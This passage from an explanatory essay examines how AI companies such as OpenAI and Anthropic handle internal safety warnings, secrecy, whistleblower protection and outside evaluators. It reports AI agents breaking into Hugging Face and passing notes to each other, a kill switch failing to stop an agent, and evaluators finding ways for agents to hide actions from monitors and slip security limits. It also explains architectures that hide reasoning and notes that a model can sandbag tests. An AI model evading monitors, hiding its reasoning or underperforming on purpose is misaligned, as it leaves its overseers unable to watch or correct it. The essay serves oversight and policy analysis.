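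Times reporters saw messages documenting the warning, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response rests on the word of the employees. The Times did not name them or the executives who replied. In the full text in DT Next, two employees also said that workers had raised similar concerns for months and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company takes all security concerns seriously, that it has internal channels for reporting them, and that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

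The employees had identified a real weakness, because OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the evaluation from which agents attacked Hugging Face. The Times did not report whether the employees' emails mentioned that evaluation. The episode is still the sceptics' most direct evidence from any AI company, because executives reportedly answered a safety concern by pointing to the release date.

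Executives might give that answer because they had misjudged the danger or because they were willing to accept it. A simple model distinguishes these explanations. Suppose a delay would cost the company *D*, an accident with probability *p* would cause harm *H*, and the company would bear a share *s* of that harm. If the company considers only its own costs, it goes ahead when *p* × *s* × *H* is less than *D*.

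Suppose delaying would cost a company $10 million, while going ahead risks an accident that would cause $500 million of harm. If executives expect the company to pay for all of the harm and put the probability at 1%, they expect to lose $5 million and go ahead. Evidence that the probability is 5% raises the expected loss to $25 million, which should stop them. But if the company would pay for only a fifth of the harm, its expected loss at 5% is still $5 million, and the executives still go ahead. A better warning can correct the estimated probability, but to raise the company's share of the harm, a government would have to make it liable for more of the damage. The alternative is to give the decision to a separate safety function.

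Two years earlier, Jan Leike had complained about priorities of this kind. Fortune (2024) quotes him saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" before he resigned, so the leadership almost certainly knew his views.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years, made a similar case in an October 2026 essay for the Atlantic. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft the company's *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he wanted several layers of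 protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

Iterative deployment can work well when early failures are small and the company treats them as warnings. NASA's experience with the O-rings is a reason to doubt that companies will always do so. Challenger's last flight followed 24 shuttle flights that had returned safely, and those successes made a damaged seal seem more acceptable.

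Robinson criticised OpenAI under his own name, and few people had a better view of its launches. But the incidents he cites, including the Hugging Face intrusion and a "kill switch" that failed to stop an agent, show that safeguards failed, not that an executive understood a particular warning and dismissed it. His reason for leaving is more relevant to the sceptics' case. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

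On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised. This is hard to reconcile with the view that companies always put schedule and money ahead of such warnings. But by then OpenAI had been under public scrutiny for two months, and another escape would have harmed it far more than before. The employees who complained about monitoring had written when hardly anyone outside the company was paying attention.

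### What OpenAI's board was not told

Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they depend on that executive for much of what they know. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples in the announcement.

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, said in a podcast the following May that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she was right, the board was poorly placed to judge whether those processes were working.

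OpenAI's new leadership disputed how much this mattered for safety. After the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, the company said that it had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security. In April 2026, The New Yorker reported on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary, the magazine alleged that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had championed in public. Neither source is neutral, because Sutskever voted to remove Altman and Amodei now runs a competitor, Anthropic. Amodei's notes from the time are still better evidence than his memory would be years later.

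Toner's account is evidence against the claim that information usually reaches decision-makers, but the events after the board dismissed Altman support the claim that authority matters more. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not make the decision last once staff and investors opposed it.

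### Why people speak up or stay silent

Some warnings never reach an executive because the person who could give them decides that speaking up is too risky. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, uses the term *psychological safety* for a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without suffering for it. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety discussed errors and sought feedback more often, and that teams that did so performed better.

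Edmondson's interest in the subject began with a study, published in 1996, that compared teams in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer mistakes with patients' medicines, but they had higher rates of detected errors. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff could talk about mistakes. His ranking almost matched the ranking by detected errors. Edmondson concluded that the better-led teams were probably more willing to report mistakes, not more likely to make them. This was an inference, since she had only eight units and no independent count of every error, but the assistant's ranking makes it much more plausible.

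People learn whether it is safe to raise a problem partly by watching what happens to others who do. After the security firm Hacktron reported its July break-in to OpenAI, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" the firm's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Outside researchers can take a dismissive answer to a newspaper, but an employee who sees a senior executive react that way may not report the next problem.

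OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 is a more serious example, although the company and the researchers disagree about the reason. In September, OpenAI's security staff asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion.

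Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's safety committees that they had followed the norms of the time, when managers were still writing the rules for working with outsiders. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting work. They wrote that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

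All three researchers had openly criticised AI development or OpenAI before they were dismissed. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had apparently tolerated their criticism, which gives some support to its side. It also makes the dismissals more alarming to colleagues, who had seen outspoken people keep their jobs and now have to guess what changed. The three say they never received a written explanation.

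### Why incident counts cannot rank companies

Edmondson's hospital result applies to the growing lists of AI incidents. According to the Times, OpenAI's models have been involved in the largest known number of them. A company's known number depends on how many incidents happen, what share the company detects and what share of those it discloses.

If company A has 40 incidents in a year, detects 75% of them and publishes 80% of those it detects, the public learns of 24. If company B has 100 incidents, detects 30% and publishes 40% of those it detects, the public learns of 12. Judged by published incidents, A would seem twice as dangerous as B, although B had two and a half times as many incidents in total.

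OpenAI has been searching months of old records, which would raise its incident count even if its agents' behaviour had improved. That does not rule out poor practices at the company. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Times that OpenAI seemed to have very bad security and sloppy training practices, and that other companies were not much better. To test such a claim, an outside evaluator could run the same search over comparable records from each company and report incidents per million agent runs. A company could also plant harmless imitation breaches and count how many its staff report. If they reported 15 of 20, that would suggest a detection rate of about 75%, provided the imitations were as hard to notice as real breaches.

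### Exit agreements and whistleblower law

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to do so. His signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to believe, though it does not prove that he had read the clause.

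The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reports that several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mentions that OpenAI had by then created an anonymous hotline for staff. Such a hotline can protect callers' identities, but the company still decides how to respond to their concerns.

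California partly filled the legal gap with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and developers may not use contracts to prevent this. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter, so that a warning reaches them even if one executive would rather ignore it.

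SB 53 also shifts part of the burden of proof to the company. Once an employee shows in court that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Retaliation is otherwise very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

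Her concerns would probably fall outside SB 53 anyway, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also offers little to an employee in Korbak's position because it does not protect disclosures to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger to the public. Congress had not passed it by early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

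These protections make it safer to give a warning, but they do not require an executive to act on one. SB 53 comes closest, because a developer that breaks its own published safety rules can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A single $1 million fine would also not change the decision in the earlier example, where delay costs $10 million.

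Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' safety rules in December 2025. One category, risk culture, covered the example set by leaders, staff awareness of risk and whether employees can speak up. Eight companies scored 10% or less on it. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for building awareness of risk into daily work, which does not by itself protect an employee who objects. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored 10% or less on having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions. OpenAI was among the best on that last measure, at 50%, because of its Safety Advisory Group, although its rules allowed its leaders to make decisions without the group.

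## What secrecy protects and what it costs

Employees who do not know what a project involves cannot warn anyone about its dangers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had this problem at its uranium enrichment plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, applied need-to-know strictly and called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium, but most of the workforce did not know what the plants were for.

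The physicist Richard Feynman's 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below* describes one result of the bomb project's secrecy. Emilio Segrè, a colleague from the Los Alamos bomb-design laboratory, was visiting Oak Ridge when he saw workers wheeling around a container of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was enriched, and they saw no reason not to. The Army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium. In solution, a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction, and the radiation can kill people nearby even without a bomb-like explosion.

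Los Alamos worked out safe limits for handling uranium at Oak Ridge and sent Feynman to explain them. An officer objected to his telling the staff how neutrons worked. Feynman answered that people could not follow safety rules they did not understand, and a colonel gave way. Engineers at Oak Ridge then began doing their own calculations and redesigning the plant. Their understanding mattered because workers who know only the limit for one container cannot tell what will happen when two containers stand side by side or a room floods.

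The scene with the colonel seems to rest on the word of Feynman, a practised storyteller looking back three decades. The background is better documented. James Gleick's biography *Genius* (1992) also covers Feynman's safety work at Oak Ridge, and Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, describes the policy that kept workers ignorant. An accident at Oak Ridge in 1958 showed that the hazard was real. The plant's specialists understood the physics well by then, but workers drained a pipe into a drum without knowing that it held enriched uranium solution as well as water. The resulting chain reaction irradiated eight people, all of whom survived.

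Secrecy also slowed the work. Feynman recalled that the young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months. Part of the speedup came from better ways of running the machines, though Feynman thought the soldiers looked for these improvements because they knew what the work was for.

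The Soviet Union obtained the bomb's design despite the compartments. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, used a close copy. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Compartments do little to stop a spy whose own job requires knowing the secret. Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss the whole project at a regular colloquium, and an advocate of restriction could blame that openness for what Fuchs leaked. But Fuchs worked on the theory of how to compress the plutonium, so he would have known the central secret under any workable rule. Compartments do more to limit what a spy like David Greenglass can take. Greenglass, a machinist, knew mainly about the parts his workshop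 made, and his sketches were much cruder.

Oak Ridge also had a Soviet agent, George Koval. He was a health physics officer and could enter many buildings because he had to check them for stray radiation. Safety specialists need wide access to be useful, and Koval's access also made him valuable to Soviet intelligence.

### American intelligence before and after 2001

In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI began looking for them only in late August 2001. On 11 September the two men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

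*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) criticised need-to-know rules for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Agencies punished people for disclosing too much and rarely rewarded them for sharing. The Commission proposed that analysts separate what they had learned from how they had learned it, and circulate the most shareable version first. Anyone who needed more detail could request it through a network that recorded each request. Sharing might not have stopped the attacks, since the FBI would still have had to find the hijackers and work out what they were planning.

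The government adopted information sharing faster than record-keeping. The State Department put a large database of diplomatic cables on a military network open to hundreds of thousands of people. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 of the cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them that November. An analyst reading 100 cables a day would need almost seven years to read them all, so an alarm on bulk copying could have caught Manning without limiting what any analyst could look up.

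The State Department cut the military network off from its database. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programmes and monitor their classified networks more closely. These measures did not stop Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, from taking many of its files in 2013. He was a system administrator, and administrators need wide access to do their jobs.

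An AI company could copy the alarm on bulk downloads, which would help protect weights and code. The alarm would do much less to protect a training method that fits in a few sentences, because a thief can read the method once and remember it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A suspected leak of this kind led to the dismissals at OpenAI on 1 October 2026. A month earlier, the news site The Information had claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Hindustan Times reported that Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers, told reporters the investigators had named Ryan Greenblatt, then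 at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI's research leaders gave their account in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They also wrote that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement did not specify what any of the three had shared or with whom.

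Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He said he had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak was on the OpenAI team working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak said he and Greenblatt had communicated through OpenAI's Slack as well as Signal. In a post quoted by the Associated Press, Balesni wrote that the three had lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

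The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have authorised Balesni to talk to Greenblatt and still have objected to something Balesni said. The Signal messages might have settled this, but some of the researchers had set them to disappear. Korbak called that a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. It protects the messages if someone steals the phone, but it also destroys evidence that an honest employee would want later. OpenAI told reporters that it had not approved the use of Signal but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

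In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. Employees cannot rely on a rule against sharing sensitive information if nobody will tell them beforehand whether a given document is sensitive.

Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, a secrecy rule can have this effect even if OpenAI was right about the three, because their colleagues do not know what the rule allowed.

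### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Negotiations over what outsiders could publish were going on at the same time. In September, Dario Amodei had said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Both companies disputed parts of this description. They worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, and one person familiar with past dealings said those secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risks.

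On 15 October Anthropic announced much more open terms for METR. Six METR employees received roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The company singled out architecture as having a high risk of leaking. According to UA.News, Anthropic encouraged its staff to share other information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, and compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic chose METR itself, however, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

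OpenAI had tried a narrower arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, starting the day after it traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

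The company received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. METR has said that OpenAI redacted some findings and that, under the pilot's terms, the evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What evaluators could examine | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The model, its raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
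| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research (July–August) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | The evaluators published a summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic (from October) | Most internal systems, but not architecture, customer data or privileged material | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it may dispute in public |

METR (2026) disclosed the June approval rule in a note at the top of its post, so readers at least knew about it. Despite its restrictions, the pilot provides the best evidence that inside access improves safety, because two outsiders found serious flaws within three weeks. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and also found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Neither exercise shows whether the companies' own staff would have found the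 same flaws given three weeks to look.

Anthropic's terms limited what METR could publish in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

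Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. If its models are making research much faster, the details of how they do so would be valuable to competitors, but would also help outsiders judge how soon the research might become too fast for humans to supervise. Readers cannot easily rely on METR's judgement instead, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

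METR's access led it to a different view from Anthropic's on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Companies set such thresholds to prepare before the danger arrives, so a disagreement about one matters even when both sides think the present risk is low.

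### Sharing what models do while hiding how they work

One proposed compromise is to restrict information about how a company builds its models but share widely what the models did and what went wrong. This would have worked for much of the Hugging Face case. Someone could have told every engineer at OpenAI that agents were leaving each other notes in Artifactory without revealing anything about how the company trained the agents. The Commission's advice to separate what analysts learned from how they learned it works the same way.

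Disclosing how a model misbehaved while keeping its training secret is less helpful when people need to know why it misbehaved, so a useful post-mortem often has to include some training details. For example, OpenAI could have told all its staff that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users without telling them what had changed in training. Another team would then have known to check for flattery, but could have used the same reward again without realising that it was the likely cause.

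Some design choices are dangerous because they make a model harder to oversee. A standard language model runs through its layers once for each fragment of text it writes, so a model with 100 layers can take about 100 steps in a row before it writes the next fragment. If engineers build a model that runs through the same layers 50 times, it can take about 5,000 steps, but people reading its written reasoning will see no more text. They may see fewer signs of a bad plan and conclude that the model has become safer.

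Under the compromise, the new design counts as a method, so only the architecture team knows about it. The monitoring team receives full reports of the model's behaviour, but it would doubt them if it knew about the design. Balesni and his colleagues worried about designs of this kind. Architecture is also one of the few subjects that METR's staff at Anthropic may not examine, although it directly affects how far anyone can trust a model's written reasoning.

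A company could share the consequence of the design instead of the design. It could tell its monitoring staff and METR that the number of unwritten steps has risen from 100 to 5,000, without explaining how it got such a model to train well. That would probably be enough to protect an ordinary trade secret. But a rival who learns the number also learns that the approach works, which may be the most valuable part of the secret. Similarly, the bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible without revealing how to build one.

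Evaluators could also look for the change without seeing the architecture. They could give each new model puzzles that need 10, 50 or 200 steps in a row, forbid it to write anything down, and record how far it gets. A sudden improvement would indicate that the model can do more hidden reasoning. The test would miss a model that deliberately underperformed, and a model that used a shortcut could appear to have taken steps it skipped.

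Information about behaviour can be dangerous too. The pilot's full report described ways to escape OpenAI's monitoring, and circulating it before the company had blocked them would have been reckless. A transcript in which a model helps with a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer. A company can set a date after which the details of a security flaw circulate unless someone makes a new case for secrecy, but it cannot do this for the pathogen transcript.

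Somebody also has to decide which category each document belongs to. A project's leader knows the subject best but has a reason to label an embarrassing result a method. A company could let a safety officer outside the project hear appeals, provided the officer is allowed to read the document. The officer would need to answer within a day or two, or staff would stop appealing.

### Tiers, emergencies and outside channels

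*Tiered access* gives different readers different versions of the same information. Anthropic is building three tiers for outside evaluators. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the third, with publication rights similar to those in the second. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

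An evaluator who hopes for a higher tier of access has a reason to be agreeable, which weakens reviews by the very groups that have no independent right to publish. Tiers also leave most readers dependent on the few who see everything. METR reduced this problem in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk by reading the unredacted report and assessing the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them (METR, 2026). Readers still could not see the missing text, but they did not have to take Anthropic's word that the redactions were reasonable.

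*Emergency access* would let a safety researcher open a restricted file without waiting for permission. The researcher states a reason, software alerts the file's owner, and someone reviews the decision afterwards. Hospitals use this method so that a doctor can read an unconscious patient's records. An AI company could use it when an agent misbehaves at night and the cause may lie in another team's training code. It might also have helped the Anthropic engineers who couldn't read their models' faulty answers because of privacy rules.

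Emergency access can become routine. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital record system in 2006 and found that staff used emergency access far too often for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that nobody could realistically check it for misuse. An AI company could keep the use of emergency access rare by giving safety staff enough ordinary access that they seldom need it.

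Reviewing emergency access afterwards cannot undo a theft. A spy with a stolen account could claim an emergency and read a training method before anyone checked the log. Emergency access is therefore safer for incident records, test results and monitoring logs, which usually reveal less in a single reading. For the most valuable methods, a company could require a second person to approve the request within a few minutes, if it keeps someone on duty to do so.

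*Approved outside channels* let employees speak to a named evaluator without asking permission each time. After the dismissals, Korbak called for clear rules on how staff may interact with auditors. On 14 October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access. One safeguard discussed that month would work against private interviews by having company employees watch the evaluators work. That might prevent a leak, but a researcher is unlikely to criticise a manager's decision in front of the manager's colleague.

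Another proposal would bar evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. This would make secrets less likely to leak between rivals, but it would also make it harder to notice when two companies had the same problem. Irregular's customers found out one by one that their models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests. An evaluator with access to two of those companies might have noticed the shared problem earlier.

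Each outside organisation is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Its precautions include letting researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to view (METR, 2026). Because of this need-to-know rule, METR could in principle miss a connection between two projects, just as the companies it examines could.

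Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August Risk Report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms, including that one part was "more reassuring than the full record". Anthropic published all three. No human reviewer could have searched so much material so quickly, and a model can't leave to work for a competitor. But the model pointed out that it had a conflict of interest, because the report assessed Claude models. A model that can read every channel in the company is also an attractive target for intruders.
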